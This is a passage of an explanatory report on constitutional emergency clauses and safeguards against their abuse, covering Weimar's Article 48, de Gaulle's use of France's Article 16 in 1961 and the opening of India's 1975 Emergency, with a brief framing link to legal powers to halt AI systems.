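# Constitutional emergency clauses in practice: France 1961, India 1975–77, Germany since 1968, and what they suggest for AI emergency powers

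## What is a constitutional emergency clause, and what is meant to stop its abuse?

A constitutional emergency clause is a provision that gives the executive extra powers, or suspends ordinary limits on it, during a defined crisis such as a war, an uprising or a natural disaster. The resulting regime may be called a state of emergency, state of siege, martial law or state of defence, among other names. France adopted the first modern clause in 1795, and Spain and the new Latin American republics soon followed its model. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that 171 countries had adopted such clauses by 2013. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014.

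A constitutional emergency clause gives a government large powers in a crisis. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide for constitution writers, lists powers to limit rights, set aside institutional checks and even delay elections. Because a government could turn such powers on its opponents, drafters attach safeguards, such as a vote of the legislature, a fixed end date or review by a court. France used its clause in 1961, and India used one from 1975 to 1977. Germany adopted an elaborate emergency constitution in 1968 but has never declared the state of defence, its regime for an actual or imminent armed attack. How the safeguards worked in these countries also bears on the newer problem of designing AI emergency powers, which are legal powers to order an AI system, developer or data centre to stop or change operation in a crisis.

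Legislators design the powers of government for normal conditions, and those powers may not be enough in a severe crisis. *Neither Normalcy nor Crisis* (Bellenghi, 2025) argues that a state under the rule of law must then provide wider powers by law rather than leave officials to act without legal authority, and that the same law can limit those powers. Alexander Hamilton took the opposite view in *The Federalist*. He argued that because the dangers to nations are infinite, "no constitutional shackles can wisely be imposed" on the power that meets them.

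Most drafters have sided against Hamilton, though some only slightly. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) compares forty constitutions and finds only two, those of Monaco and of Bosnia and Herzegovina, with no provisions on emergencies. Eleven more contain only short, vague references. Ordinary statutes can still provide emergency law in these countries.

### The parts of a clause

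Afghanistan's 2004 constitution put several of the parts of an emergency clause into two sentences, which the Constitutional Design Group's *State of Emergency* (2011) reprints as a sample for drafters. If war, serious rebellion, natural disaster or something similar made it impossible to protect the nation's survival by ordinary constitutional means, the president could declare an emergency with the National Assembly's confirmation. To extend it beyond two months, the president needed the assembly's agreement again.

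The trigger is the condition that must exist before anyone may declare an emergency. Some drafters name events, such as invasion or flood. Others describe the kind of threat, as in Slovenia's "a great and general danger". Bellenghi finds four recurring criteria in the laws of EU member states: the threat is severe, it comes suddenly, ordinary tools cannot cope with it, and it needs an immediate response. A looser trigger leaves more to the judgement of whoever declares the emergency, so Bellenghi wants criteria precise enough that someone else can review the declaration. Bellenghi answers the objection that nobody can define the unpredictable in advance by arguing that every law has to deal with cases its drafters did not foresee. The permitted grounds have multiplied. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that 6.9% of emergency constitutions named some kind of national disaster in 1950, and 37.6% in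 2017.

The declaration is the formal act that brings the regime into force. In 2017 the head of state could make it under 81% of emergency constitutions, up from 59% in 1950. Legislative confirmation is a vote required for the emergency to begin or continue. Over the same period, the share of constitutions that required approval from someone other than the declarer rose from 44% to 56%, but in some countries the approver is the cabinet, which is a weaker check where its members owe their posts to the person declaring. A legislature also cannot confirm an emergency if it has been dissolved. Some governments have dissolved theirs, and in 2017 only 15% of emergency provisions expressly prohibited this.

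Once a state of emergency is in force, the executive may be able to issue decrees, deploy soldiers at home, search houses without a warrant, censor the press or raise forced loans. A few provisions protect the government itself. Armenia's 1995 constitution, for example, ruled out votes of no confidence during an emergency. Other constitutions limit the government by barring constitutional amendments during the emergency or by making every decree lapse when it ends.

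Drafters limit the suspension of rights in two main ways. They can list the rights the government may suspend, which keeps all others in force, or the rights it may not suspend, which leaves the rest open to suspension. Horváth considers the first method more protective in principle, but notes that much depends on which rights are on each list. The rights that constitutions most often let governments restrict include the inviolability of the home, freedom of movement, private correspondence and freedom of assembly. Courts can still enforce non-suspendable rights throughout an emergency.

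Of the ten European constitutions that list suspendable rights, five allow some departure from habeas corpus, the court procedure that makes the state justify holding a prisoner or release them. Without it, a government can imprison people without trial to prevent conduct it expects from them, a practice called preventive detention, and no judge can ask for its reasons.

Under a time limit, an emergency or a measure lapses on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Republican Rome set a limit of six months. The share of constitutions that set a time limit and require the legislature to approve any extension rose from a little under 19% in 1979 to 35.9% in 2017. A majority can still keep an emergency going indefinitely by renewing it without much thought. To prevent this, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that the majority needed to prolong an emergency should grow the longer it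 lasts, so that an ever smaller minority can end it.

Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether an emergency declaration, or a measure taken under it, is lawful. Bjørnskov and Voigt contrast two older traditions. Under the French state of siege, the legislature monitors the government while the emergency lasts. Under British martial law, the regular courts review the government's actions, but only after the emergency ends, so anyone imprisoned during it has to wait. Defenders of this delay argue that a government in a crisis needs to act quickly. Ackerman and others doubt that courts are an effective check because they have a dismal record of constraining governments in emergencies.

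Bjørnskov and Voigt think it reasonable to give the power to end an emergency to someone other than the person who exercises the emergency powers, since whoever exercises them has the most to lose by giving them up.

### Six elements, scored

To compare clauses across countries, Bjørnskov and Voigt built an Index of Emergency Powers from six elements. A higher score means more power for the executive.

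| Element | How Bjørnskov and Voigt score it |
|---|---|
| Declaration | 2 if the head of government or the government declares; 1 if the rule is vague; 0 if the legislature or another body, mainly a court, declares |
| Approval | 3 if nobody need approve; 2 if the head of government or the government approves; 1 if the rule is vague; 0 if the legislature or another body, mainly a court, approves |
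| Conditions | 3 for "internal security" or "general danger"; 2 for an economic emergency or a threat to the constitution; 1 for other or vague grounds; 0 for war and natural disaster only |
| Dissolution | 1 if someone can dissolve parliament during the emergency; 0 if not |
| Rights | 3 if the government can suspend all rights; 2 for some; 1 if the rule is vague; 0 for none |
| Censorship and expropriation | 1 for censorship; 2 for expropriation without due compensation |

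The first three elements measure how hard it is for the government to declare an emergency, and the last three measure what it gains by declaring one. Each element and the total are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ghana's 1957 independence constitution scored 0.14. Its 1969 successor scored 0.51, after drafters gave the head of government the sole power to declare an emergency and widened the grounds for doing so. Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71.

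The index is a limited guide to safeguards. It weights its six elements equally because no accepted theory ranks them. It has no separate element for time limits, judicial review or the power to end an emergency, although a detainee or an opposition party may depend most on these. The scores also describe constitutional texts rather than conduct, and democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. The text still seems to matter in some settings, since *State of Emergency* (2024), a book by the index's creators, reports a slower return to normal where the clause gives the executive more power.

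### Weimar's Article 48

Later drafters most wanted to avoid repeating Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution. If public order and security were "seriously disturbed or endangered", the president could take "the measures necessary for their restoration", using the armed forces if need be. The president could also suspend, "wholly or in part", seven articles on fundamental rights, which covered personal liberty, the home, private communications, free expression, assembly, association and property. The quotations are from the English text in German History in Documents and Images, *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*.

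Under the index's rules, the article would get the top score for its conditions, because disturbed public order is an internal-security ground. It would score 2 out of 3 for approval, because the president needed consent to begin, but only from within the government. The president had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, without delay, and the Reichstag could vote to annul the measures. Under Article 50, the chancellor or a minister had to countersign every decree. But the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor and could call new Reichstag elections at will, so he had some control over both checks on his power. The suspension of rights was supposed to be temporary, but the constitution set no end date.

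German governments invoked the article more than 250 times between the wars, according to Starski's *Germany*, a study of the country's emergency law. Presidents' use of it changed over that period. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* counts 63 uses by President Friedrich Ebert in 1923–24, mostly in response to economic dangers, and notes that he gave the powers back after a short period each time. His successor, Paul von Hindenburg, invoked it 60 times in 1932 alone. By then decrees had become a substitute for legislation. The legal magazine JUSTICE says Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's minority government, in office until May 1932, relied more on Hindenburg's decrees than on laws the Reichstag passed.

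After the Reichstag building burned in 1933, Adolf Hitler drew on this precedent to pass the Enabling Act, which gave him unlimited power and ended the Reichstag as an active force. The museum does not blame Article 48 alone for the republic's collapse. That caution is supported by the fact that Ebert returned the emergency powers, while Hindenburg ruled by them under the same text. But the text had no reliable way to stop a president who used the powers as Hindenburg did. Starski calls Weimar a "negative blueprint" for the German rules of 1968.

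### What counts as abuse

Abuse needs a definition that someone can check against the record. An executive abuses an emergency clause if it does any of the following:

- It declares an emergency when the required conditions do not exist.
- It uses the powers for ends unrelated to the danger.
- It prolongs them after the danger has passed.
- It uses them to disable the checks that could end the emergency or remove the government.

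The first test compares the trigger with the facts at the time of the declaration, and the second compares each measure with the danger it was meant to address. The third depends mostly on dates, though governments and their critics may disagree about when a danger ended. The fourth is the hardest to apply, because a real crisis can justify some of the steps a government might take to abuse its powers. For example, a flood may force a government to postpone an election, but it doesn't justify arresting opposition candidates.

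None of the four tests depends on whether the government broke the law. Using emergency powers is unlawful when it breaches the constitution's terms, for example when a president skips a required vote. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declared emergencies as unlawful. Such a count leaves out abuse that the constitution permits.

Israel shows that emergency powers can be abused lawfully. The Knesset, its parliament, may lawfully renew the state of emergency every year. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how renewal became routine and how governments came to use emergency mechanisms for matters unrelated to national security. The Supreme Court has limited the use of emergency regulations, but the declaration has stayed in place. Use for unrelated matters meets the second test of abuse even if every renewal was valid.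 A government can also act unlawfully without abusing its emergency powers, for example by filing a notice late during a genuine disaster. Unlawful use calls for someone able to enforce the existing rules, but if the abuse is lawful, the rules themselves need to change.

### Judging a safeguard

This report gives each safeguard in each crisis one of five verdicts. A safeguard *held* if it constrained the executive when tested, and *failed* if it did not. It was *removed* if the government abolished it during the crisis, *absent* if it never existed, and *untested* if it never faced a test. The verdicts apply to individual safeguards rather than countries because a court may fail in the same emergency in which an election deadline holds.

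A safeguard is tested only when an executive wants to go further than it allows. Ebert returned his powers each time, which is some evidence about Ebert but very little about whether the Reichstag could have made him do so. Quiet years under a clause may mean that the safeguards deterred misuse, that no crisis came, or that the people in office had no wish to abuse their powers. An untested safeguard still has value because it may deter abuse, but it is not evidence that the design works.

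France used its emergency clause briefly, India's government abused its clause for much longer, and Germany, which has the most elaborate rules of the three, has never declared a state of defence. The French case can show what restrained a president who had taken exceptional powers, and the Indian case can show what happens when a government attacks the safeguards themselves. Because the three countries were chosen for their contrasts, they cannot show how often emergency clauses lead to abuse. They also differ in their party systems, their courts and the dangers they faced, and any of these differences might explain an outcome that seems at first to result from a clause.

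## How did France use Article 16 in 1961?

Article 16 of France's 1958 constitution lets the president take whatever measures a grave crisis requires. President Charles de Gaulle invoked it in 1961, after four retired generals seized power in Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but de Gaulle held the exceptional powers for just over five months in total.

### The text of 1958

Article 16 allowed the president to take the measures that circumstances required if two conditions were met at once. The institutions of the Republic, the nation's independence, its territory or its international commitments had to be under serious and immediate threat. The regular functioning of the constitutional public authorities, such as the government and Parliament, also had to be "interrupted". A month after the emergency ended, the jurist Chevallier collected the official texts in *L'article 16 de la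 Constitution Française* (1962) and judged de Gaulle's conduct against them.

Before acting, the president had to consult the prime minister, the presidents of the National Assembly and the Senate, and the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), but none of them could stop him. The president of the Republic and the presidents of the two chambers each appoint three of the Council's nine members. He also had to address the nation and consult the Council again about each measure. The measures had to aim to give the public authorities the means to do their work again "in the shortest time". Parliament met as of right, without being summoned, and nobody could dissolve the National Assembly while the president held the powers.

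A separate law of November 1958 required the Council to publish its opinion on the two conditions, with reasons. The law did not require it to publish its opinions on the measures, and in 1961 those stayed secret. Chevallier considered this a serious loss, because only public opinion could give the Council's advice any force.

Article 16 had no time limit and required no legislative confirmation, so it lacked both safeguards considered in this report. A 1974 constitutional bill in the Sénat notes that the article also had no express rule on how the emergency should end. Chevallier reads a kind of time limit into the words "in the shortest time", but on that reading only the president can decide when the time is up.

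Article 16 was looser than Weimar's Article 48 because Parliament could not vote to annul the president's measures and no minister had to countersign them. It was stricter in that the president could not dissolve the National Assembly while using the emergency powers.

### The putsch and the declaration

Algeria was French territory in 1961, and France had been fighting an independence movement there since 1954. In January 1961 de Gaulle held a referendum on Algerian self-determination, which 75% of voters in mainland France and 69% in Algeria approved. Some settlers and soldiers who opposed self-determination formed the Secret Army Organisation (OAS) and turned to terrorism, according to *非常措置権発動のための必要条件* (Minamino 2002), a Japanese commentary on the Council's opinion. On the night of 21–22 April the retired generals Maurice Challe, Raoul Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller led a rising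 in Algiers.

The government first declared an *état d'urgence* on 22 April. This type of state of emergency, which France used again from 2015 to 2017, rests on a statute rather than on the constitution. Chevallier takes the declaration as a sign that nobody planned to use Article 16 straight away. But de Gaulle wrote to the Constitutional Council the same day to ask about Article 16, and the Council replied on 23 April.

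The Conseil constitutionnel's *Avis du 23 avril 1961* (1961) found that both conditions were met because the rebels had usurped the state's authority in Algeria and were issuing orders that only Parliament and the government could lawfully issue. The rebels had also imprisoned the highest civil and military officials there, along with a member of the government, and had declared that they aimed to take power in the whole country.

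The threat was plain, but the second condition, that the public authorities' functioning be "interrupted", was harder to satisfy. The government was still working in Paris, and Parliament was about to open its spring session on schedule. The Council instead found that the authorities could not function "in a regular manner", which is a weaker standard. Chevallier thinks the Council changed the wording deliberately. It could have reached the same result more narrowly by finding that the authorities' functioning was interrupted in Algeria. The looser wording mattered later because a government facing a terrorist campaign can argue for months that its institutions are not working regularly.

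De Gaulle received Prime Minister Michel Debré and the presidents of the two chambers on 23 April. They gave their advice orally, and it was not published. That evening he told the nation that he had decided to apply Article 16 and would take, "directly if need be", the measures that seemed to him required. The formal decision had two short articles and gave no reasons of its own.

It is hard to say how much the Council's opinion restrained de Gaulle. Chevallier thinks a president could not politically defy an unfavourable published opinion, though the drafters of the 1974 Senate bill observed that he could legally do so. Neither view was tested in 1961, because the Council agreed with de Gaulle. An article in the *Revue de droit bilingue* (2022) treats the episode as confirming the modest role that the Fifth Republic seemed to reserve for the Council.

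The revolt was over before the end of the month. Chevallier writes that once the rebels surrendered, nothing prevented the public authorities from working normally.

### Sixteen decisions

De Gaulle took 16 general decisions under Article 16. Senator Pierre Marcilhacy counted 18 texts because he included the decisions that began and ended the emergency. The table groups the 16 decisions by subject, using Chevallier's list.

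| Subject | Dates in 1961 | What the decisions did | Extended beyond September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention and police powers | 24 April (three decisions) | Prolonged the *état d'urgence*; widened the use of house arrest and internment; raised the normal limit on police custody from 5 to 15 days | The first two, until 15 July 1962; the custody rule, no |
| Courts and criminal procedure | 27 April, 3 May, 4 May | Created a High Military Tribunal and a second military tribunal; set special rules for criminal investigations | The courts, until a date to be set by law; the special rules, until 15 July 1962 |
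| Publications | 27 April | Allowed bans on writings that supported subversion | Until 15 July 1962 |
| Soldiers, police and officials | 24 April, 25 April, 7 June (two), 8 June, 8 September | Allowed dismissals and removals; halved the seniority that soldiers needed for promotion | No |
| Judges in Algeria | 26 April, 17 June | Set rules for judges' postings | No |
| Winding up | 29 September | Extended six of the earlier decisions | – |

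The internment decision allowed preventive detention. It built on an October 1958 ordinance against people who endangered public security by helping the Algerian rebels. De Gaulle extended the ordinance to anyone who took part in or encouraged subversion, so the state could now use it against people who wanted to keep Algeria French.

The High Military Tribunal tried people accused of crimes against state security and military discipline in connection with the events in Algeria. The second military court tried those who had not been sent to the first. Under the decision of 3 May, it could try offences committed before the period of exceptional powers ended, so prolonging the emergency also extended its jurisdiction to later offences.

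The second test of abuse is whether de Gaulle used his powers for unrelated ends, and the record suggests he did not. Chevallier finds that every decision dealt strictly with the consequences of the putsch, and that the government used ordinary legal powers where it could, for example to recall reservists. De Gaulle did not legislate on neighbouring subjects such as the administration of Algeria, though Chevallier thinks it would have been tempting. The rule on faster promotion was probably also a response to the putsch, since the army was removing officers and would have needed to replace them.

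For almost twelve weeks in the summer of 1961, de Gaulle held exceptional powers without using them for any new general measure. He took ten of his 16 decisions under Article 16 between 24 April and 4 May and four more in June. After 17 June he took none until 8 September, when he extended an earlier measure on the removal of police officers. The last decision, on 29 September, settled which measures would continue after the emergency powers ended.

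On the day he gave up Article 16, de Gaulle kept some of the measures taken under it in force. The *état d'urgence*, internment, the bans on publications and the special rules of procedure would last until 15 July 1962 unless Parliament legislated otherwise. The military courts would continue until a date Parliament would set.

Of these extensions, Chevallier accepts the one for the courts, because they had cases to finish and would then have no more work. He calls the extension of the *état d'urgence* a technical error, because ordinary legislation already provided for it. He condemns the other three, on internment, press bans and special procedure, because they removed normal protections from individuals. In his view, only an Act of Parliament could do that once the constitution was operating normally again. He concedes that Parliament would probably have passed such laws without difficulty,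 but thinks the president still should have asked.

His objection is a reason to treat the emergency's end date as an imperfect measure of restraint. Someone interned in the summer of 1961 under the decision of 24 April gained little when the emergency formally ended in September, because the power to intern continued for another nine and a half months.

### Parliament's narrowing role

Parliament met on 25 April, both as of right and in its ordinary spring session. De Gaulle told its members in a message that Article 16 would not change their work of legislating and supervising the government, except on measures he had taken or would take under the article. Parliament's other work did continue unchanged while the session lasted. On 18 July, for example, deputies had the third reading of a bill on the organisation of the Paris region before them, according to the Assemblée nationale's *1re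 Séance du Mardi 18 Juillet 1961* (1961).

Deputies could debate the emergency, but they could not vote to confirm, amend or annul the measures taken under Article 16.

The conflict came after the spring session closed on 22 July. Farmers had been protesting that summer, and parliamentary group leaders wanted to discuss agriculture. Because Article 16 was in force, Parliament could still meet without a summons from the president. The Senate arranged to meet on 5 September and the Assembly on 12 September.

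De Gaulle replied on 31 August in a letter to Debré, intended for the presidents of the two chambers. He would not prevent the meetings, and members could talk about agriculture while ministers listened, but he would consider it unconstitutional for the meetings to produce any legislation. In his view, Parliament's right to meet existed so that it could be heard in a national emergency. He recalled its "scandalous absence" in June 1940, when France fell to Germany. He thought farm prices, though important, could wait for the ordinary session in October.

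The letter's interpretation of the clause has some merit. If Parliament met as of right because of a military revolt, it is not obvious that it should use the session to set farm prices. But de Gaulle also wrote that the situation on 22 July had been "much less tense" than in April. He was using the return of calm to limit Parliament's powers while keeping his own under Article 16.

When the Assembly met on 12 September, it had two bills by deputies on its agenda, one on farm prices and one on farmers' social benefits, but it debated neither. Debré had objected to them under the letter's reading of Article 16 and also under Article 40 of the constitution, which bars deputies from proposing laws that increase public spending. A majority of the finance committee's leading members had accepted the Article 40 objection. Ordinary rules were therefore enough to stop these two bills, and the letter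 ruled out any others.

The Assemblée nationale's *Séance du Mardi 12 Septembre 1961* (1961), the official record of the sitting, opens with a tribute to de Gaulle, who had just survived an assassination attempt. Group leaders from the Socialists to the conservative Independents then protested. Pierre Portolano, who represented a constituency in Algeria, said the government was contradicting itself, because in April it had told deputies that they could deliberate on anything except Article 16 and now it was telling them that they could deliberate only on Article 16. Debré answered that deputies had never been allowed to deliberate on the measures but had always been allowed to discuss the events behind them. The deputy Georges Bidault called out to ask about the vote.

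The Socialist leader Francis Leenhardt announced a motion of censure, and 72 deputies signed it. Normally the Assembly can bring down the government by passing such a motion, and the president can respond by dissolving the Assembly. Article 16 ruled out dissolution, so if the motion was admissible, deputies could dismiss the government without risking their seats.

Nobody wanted to decide whether it was admissible:

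- On 12 September the Assembly's bureau, its governing committee, left the question to the Assembly's president, Jacques Chaban-Delmas. He told deputies that he would seek the Constitutional Council's opinion.
- On 14 September the Conseil constitutionnel declined to answer. The constitution strictly defined the cases in which the Council could rule or advise, and neither Article 16 nor any other provision covered this one. The Socialist deputy André Chandernagor had predicted as much two days earlier.
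- On 19 September Chaban-Delmas ruled the motion inadmissible.

Chaban-Delmas reasoned that no text regulated relations between Parliament and the government under Article 16. Article 5 of the constitution makes the president responsible for the regular functioning of the public authorities, so he concluded that de Gaulle could set the missing rules. He found them in the message of 25 April and the letter of 31 August, which together meant that Parliament could not legislate outside its normal sessions. The government in turn could not use its ordinary power to force a bill through by staking its survival on it. To keep the balance, the Assembly had to give up its corresponding power, the motion of censure.

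The ban on dissolution was meant to protect the Assembly from the president, but it became a reason to take away the Assembly's power over the government, under rules the president set in his own letters. Chevallier defends the outcome, arguing that without the threat of dissolution a censure motion would have had every chance of passing, and governments would have been less secure in a crisis than in normal times. He accepts that the president was "judge and party" in interpreting the clause, but thinks the constitution deliberately relied on the president's integrity. This is a weak safeguard, because emergency clauses need limits mainly for presidents who lack that integrity.

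In the same debate, Chandernagor replied to de Gaulle's remark about 1940. He said Parliament's failure that June was precisely that it had relied on one man to save the state. He then led the Socialists out of the chamber.

Parliament's one remaining formal option was Article 68, which allowed it to send the president before a High Court, made up of members of both chambers, for high treason. Chevallier calls this Parliament's supreme weapon, but it was far too drastic for a dispute about when an emergency should end.

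### Why the emergency lasted until September

De Gaulle ended the use of Article 16 by a decision of 29 September, again without giving reasons. In a broadcast on 2 October, he said that the alarm seemed to have faded and that he had used the powers only in a narrow field. He added that they remained fully available as the supreme guarantee of the country and the state.

The timing suggests another motive. The autumn session was due to open on 3 October. Chaban-Delmas had ruled that deputies could not table a censure motion outside a normal session, which implied that they could within one. If Article 16 had still been in force, they could have voted against the government with no risk of dissolution. By ending it a few days earlier, de Gaulle recovered the power to dissolve the Assembly. No document shows that this was his reason, but Chevallier is certain that the unrest in Parliament influenced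 the decision. If so, the right to meet had some effect even after deputies lost the right to vote.

Defenders of the long emergency can point to terrorism. The OAS continued its attacks after the generals' defeat, and one nearly killed de Gaulle. Chevallier offers this as a possible explanation for the emergency's length, along with the Council's looser version of the second condition, since one can argue that institutions threatened by terrorists are not working regularly. He also thinks the president may have wanted time to punish the rebels and regain control of the army and the administration.

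Chevallier still concluded that the emergency was abnormally long. In his view, de Gaulle could have announced its end sooner, and nothing de Gaulle said explained why he chose 30 September rather than 30 August or 30 October. Because the prolongation was abnormal, Chevallier thought it would probably not become a precedent.

In October 1961 Marcilhacy introduced a bill to repeal Article 16, *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle tendant à abroger l'article 16* (Marcilhacy, 1961), in which he called the clause useless and ineffective. He argued that life that summer had been agitated but normal, that the public authorities had the means to do their work, and that five months of exceptional powers had produced only police measures. He conceded that one could call de Gaulle's use of the powers moderate, even "paternal", but objected that the clause made citizens dependent on one man's moderation.

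Events after September weaken the argument that terrorism made Article 16 necessary. During a censure debate in December, six bombs exploded in Paris and seven in Algiers, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Motion of Censure*. The government faced the attacks without Article 16, and the motion fell 77 votes short of the 276 it needed. If terrorism had made Article 16 necessary in September, it should have done so in December too. The government did still have internment, the press bans and the military courts, all of which came from Article 16. That supports keeping particular measures, ideally by statute, but doesn't show why the president needed a general power to create new ones.

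By the third test of abuse, de Gaulle probably kept the powers for longer than the danger justified. The gap in his decisions after 17 June and his own description of a calmer July both suggest this, although the OAS attacks make it hard to say exactly when he should have stopped. Nobody outside the presidency had the authority to decide that. Since a reform in 2008, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council after 30 days to examine whether the conditions for using the powers still hold, according to a document of the Assemblée nationale.

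### What the courts would review

Rubin de Servens and several others asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decision of 3 May 1961 that had created the second military tribunal. The court can annul unlawful acts of the executive, but it did not rule until 2 March 1962, five months after the use of Article 16 had ended. *La justiciabilité des actes de l'administration*, Guillaumin's course materials on administrative law, reprints the core of the judgment.

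The court first considered de Gaulle's decision to apply Article 16. It classed this as an act of government, a political decision that the administrative courts refuse to review. The court would therefore not examine whether the decision was lawful or how long the emergency lasted. The Greek legal site ddikastes.gr (2026) also lists decrees dissolving the National Assembly or putting a bill to referendum as acts of government.

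To decide which emergency measures it could review, the court used the constitution's ordinary division between legislation and regulation. Article 34 lists the subjects on which only Parliament may legislate, including criminal procedure, new types of court and the basic guarantees of civil liberties. Article 37 leaves everything else to government regulation. Under Article 16 the president could act in both fields. His measures on Article 34 subjects counted as legislation, which the administrative courts could not review, while those on Article 37 subjects counted as regulations and could be challenged. The decision of 3 May created a new type of court and set its procedure, so it counted as legislation and the court dismissed the case.

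Courts could not review legislative decisions under Article 16 because French judges did not review statutes. Massot (2013), in *Le Conseil d'État face aux circonstances exceptionnelles*, traces this rule to a 1936 judgment in which the Conseil d'État held that it could not test a law against higher principles. The Constitutional Council could do so, but only for laws that Parliament had passed and the president had not yet promulgated. Legislative decisions under Article 16 never went through Parliament, so the Constitutional Council could not review them either. In its report for the 1974–75 session, a Sénat committee proposed that the Constitutional Council should review some Article 16 decisions.

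Article 34 lists the subjects that matter most to individual freedom, and the need for an Act of Parliament normally protects them. Under Article 16, the division perversely meant that the more deeply a measure affected liberty, the more likely it was to count as legislation and escape review. People harmed by the emergency could mostly challenge only the less serious measures.

Seven months later, in *Canal*, the Conseil d'État did annul a special military court, but that court had nothing to do with Article 16. Accounts of the period can easily make the ruling look like the moment when judges resisted de Gaulle's emergency powers.

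In April 1962 French voters approved by referendum a law that let the president carry out the government's declarations of 19 March on peace in Algeria. On 1 June de Gaulle used this law to create a Military Court of Justice by ordinance. Three men held in the Santé prison in Paris challenged the ordinance, and on 19 October the Conseil d'État ruled in their favour.

The judges held that the referendum law had only allowed the president to use his regulatory power, for a limited purpose, on subjects that normally belonged to Parliament. It had not given him legislative power itself. The ordinance was therefore an administrative act, and they could review it. They accepted that the law could permit a special court for offences linked to Algeria, but such a court could restrict the essential rights of the defence only as far as was indispensable for carrying out the declarations. The ordinance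 seriously infringed general principles of criminal law, in particular through the court's procedure and the exclusion of any appeal. The judges found nothing to show that this was necessary, so they annulled the ordinance.

In March the Conseil d'État had refused to examine a special military tribunal, and in October it struck one down for going further than necessary. The rulings differed because the tribunals had different legal bases. *Canal* is therefore evidence that French judges were willing to restrain de Gaulle when they thought they had jurisdiction, but not that judicial review constrained him under Article 16, where the court had ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the most serious measures.

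Special courts continued after the annulment. On 4 January 1963 the Assemblée nationale adopted a bill on a new State Security Court, which became law on 15 January. A second bill, in February, would provisionally keep the military tribunal and the Military Court of Justice in office to finish any case in which hearings or deliberations were under way when their mandates expired. Marcilhacy (1963) presented this second bill to the Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Lois constitutionnelles*, less than two years after he had tried to repeal Article 16.

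The Senate rejected the bill, and a joint committee failed to agree on a text, as the government's letter to the Assemblée nationale (1963) reported on 18 February. The deputies then passed the bill a second time, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi* (1963). This vote to let the Military Court of Justice finish its cases came four months after the Conseil d'État had annulled the ordinance creating that court.

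## How was India's 1975 Emergency declared, approved and used?

India's constitution, unlike France's, required Parliament to approve an emergency. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared one on 25 June 1975 and began jailing its opponents. Gandhi easily won Parliament's approval four weeks later. Her party then used its majority to stop courts from reviewing the declaration and to postpone the next election. The Emergency ended on 21 March 1977, just after Gandhi lost an election she had called.

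### Article 352 in June 1975

Article 352 let the president proclaim an emergency if "satisfied" that war, external aggression or "internal disturbance" threatened the security of India or any part of it. Imminent danger of a disturbance was enough. This was the original 1950 wording, as given in an online edition of the Constitution of India's *Part XVIII*. India's president normally acts on ministers' advice, so in practice the prime minister held the power.

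In August 1949, the chairman of the drafting committee replaced "domestic violence" in the 1948 draft with the looser phrase "internal disturbance" so that the emergency clause would cover a wider range of situations. Several members of the Constituent Assembly feared that the clause made the president too powerful, and one proposed that he should act only on the advice of his ministers. Another member answered that Parliament would have to approve any declaration. The Assembly did not add the proposed requirement, so parliamentary approval became the article's main safeguard.

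The requirement for parliamentary approval was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A proclamation lapsed after two months unless a simple majority approved it in both the directly elected Lok Sabha and the Rajya Sabha, most of whose members are chosen by state legislatures. Once approved, the emergency needed no further vote and continued until the president revoked it by another proclamation.

India was already under an emergency in June 1975. The president had declared it in 1971, during a war with Pakistan that lasted less than two weeks, and it had never been lifted. In *1975*, an extract from his memoirs, Pranab Mukherjee recalls Gandhi telling him that she had not known she could declare an emergency for internal disturbance. Mukherjee was then a junior minister and later became India's president.

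Under Article 358, any proclamation of emergency automatically freed the state from its duty to respect Article 19, which protected free speech, assembly and movement. That duty had therefore been suspended since 1971. Article 359 also let the president suspend the right to ask a court to enforce other fundamental rights.

### The night of 25 June

Gandhi's Congress party had a large majority, but from 1974 it faced growing protests over prices, unemployment and corruption. SATHEE's *The Crisis of Democratic Order*, a school textbook chapter, describes how student protests in Gujarat that January ended with the central government taking over the state. In Bihar, Jayaprakash Narayan, a veteran of the independence movement, led a similar campaign and became the opposition's leading figure.

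On 12 June 1975 a judge of the Allahabad High Court ruled that Gandhi had misused government machinery in her 1971 election campaign and disqualified her from elected office for six years. Raj Narain, the socialist she had defeated, had brought the case. *The Emergency in India* (2025), by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, reports that the Supreme Court then granted a conditional stay that let her remain prime minister and attend Parliament but not vote there. Opposition parties demanded that she resign and planned a civil disobedience campaign in Delhi from 29 June.

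Much of what we know about the declaration comes from evidence given to the Shah Commission, the official inquiry that followed the Emergency. Siddhartha Shankar Ray, the chief minister of West Bengal and a close adviser to Indira Gandhi, testified that she called him in on the morning of 25 June. She said the country was drifting into chaos and read him intelligence reports about a rally that Narayan would address that evening. She had told him before that India needed "shock treatment". At about 5 p.m. Ray suggested using Article 352. They went to President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, who listened for up to half an hour, asked for the exact words of the constitution and told Gandhi to make her recommendation.

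At the rally, Narayan repeated his appeal to the police and armed forces not to obey "illegal and unconstitutional orders", according to Outlook's *Dark Chapter & Worse*.

At about 10.30 p.m. Gandhi sent for the home minister, K. Brahmananda Reddy. He told her that the powers available under the 1971 emergency could deal with the situation. She replied that the government had examined this and that a new declaration was necessary. Reddy then signed a letter to President Ahmed on plain paper rather than ministerial letterhead, and Ahmed signed the proclamation a few minutes before midnight.

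Reddy gave this evidence after Gandhi had lost power, when, as Mukherjee observes, many of those involved were putting all the blame on her. But the government's actions support Reddy's account. It made the arrests under the 1971 Maintenance of Internal Security Act (MISA) and based press censorship on rules from the same year.

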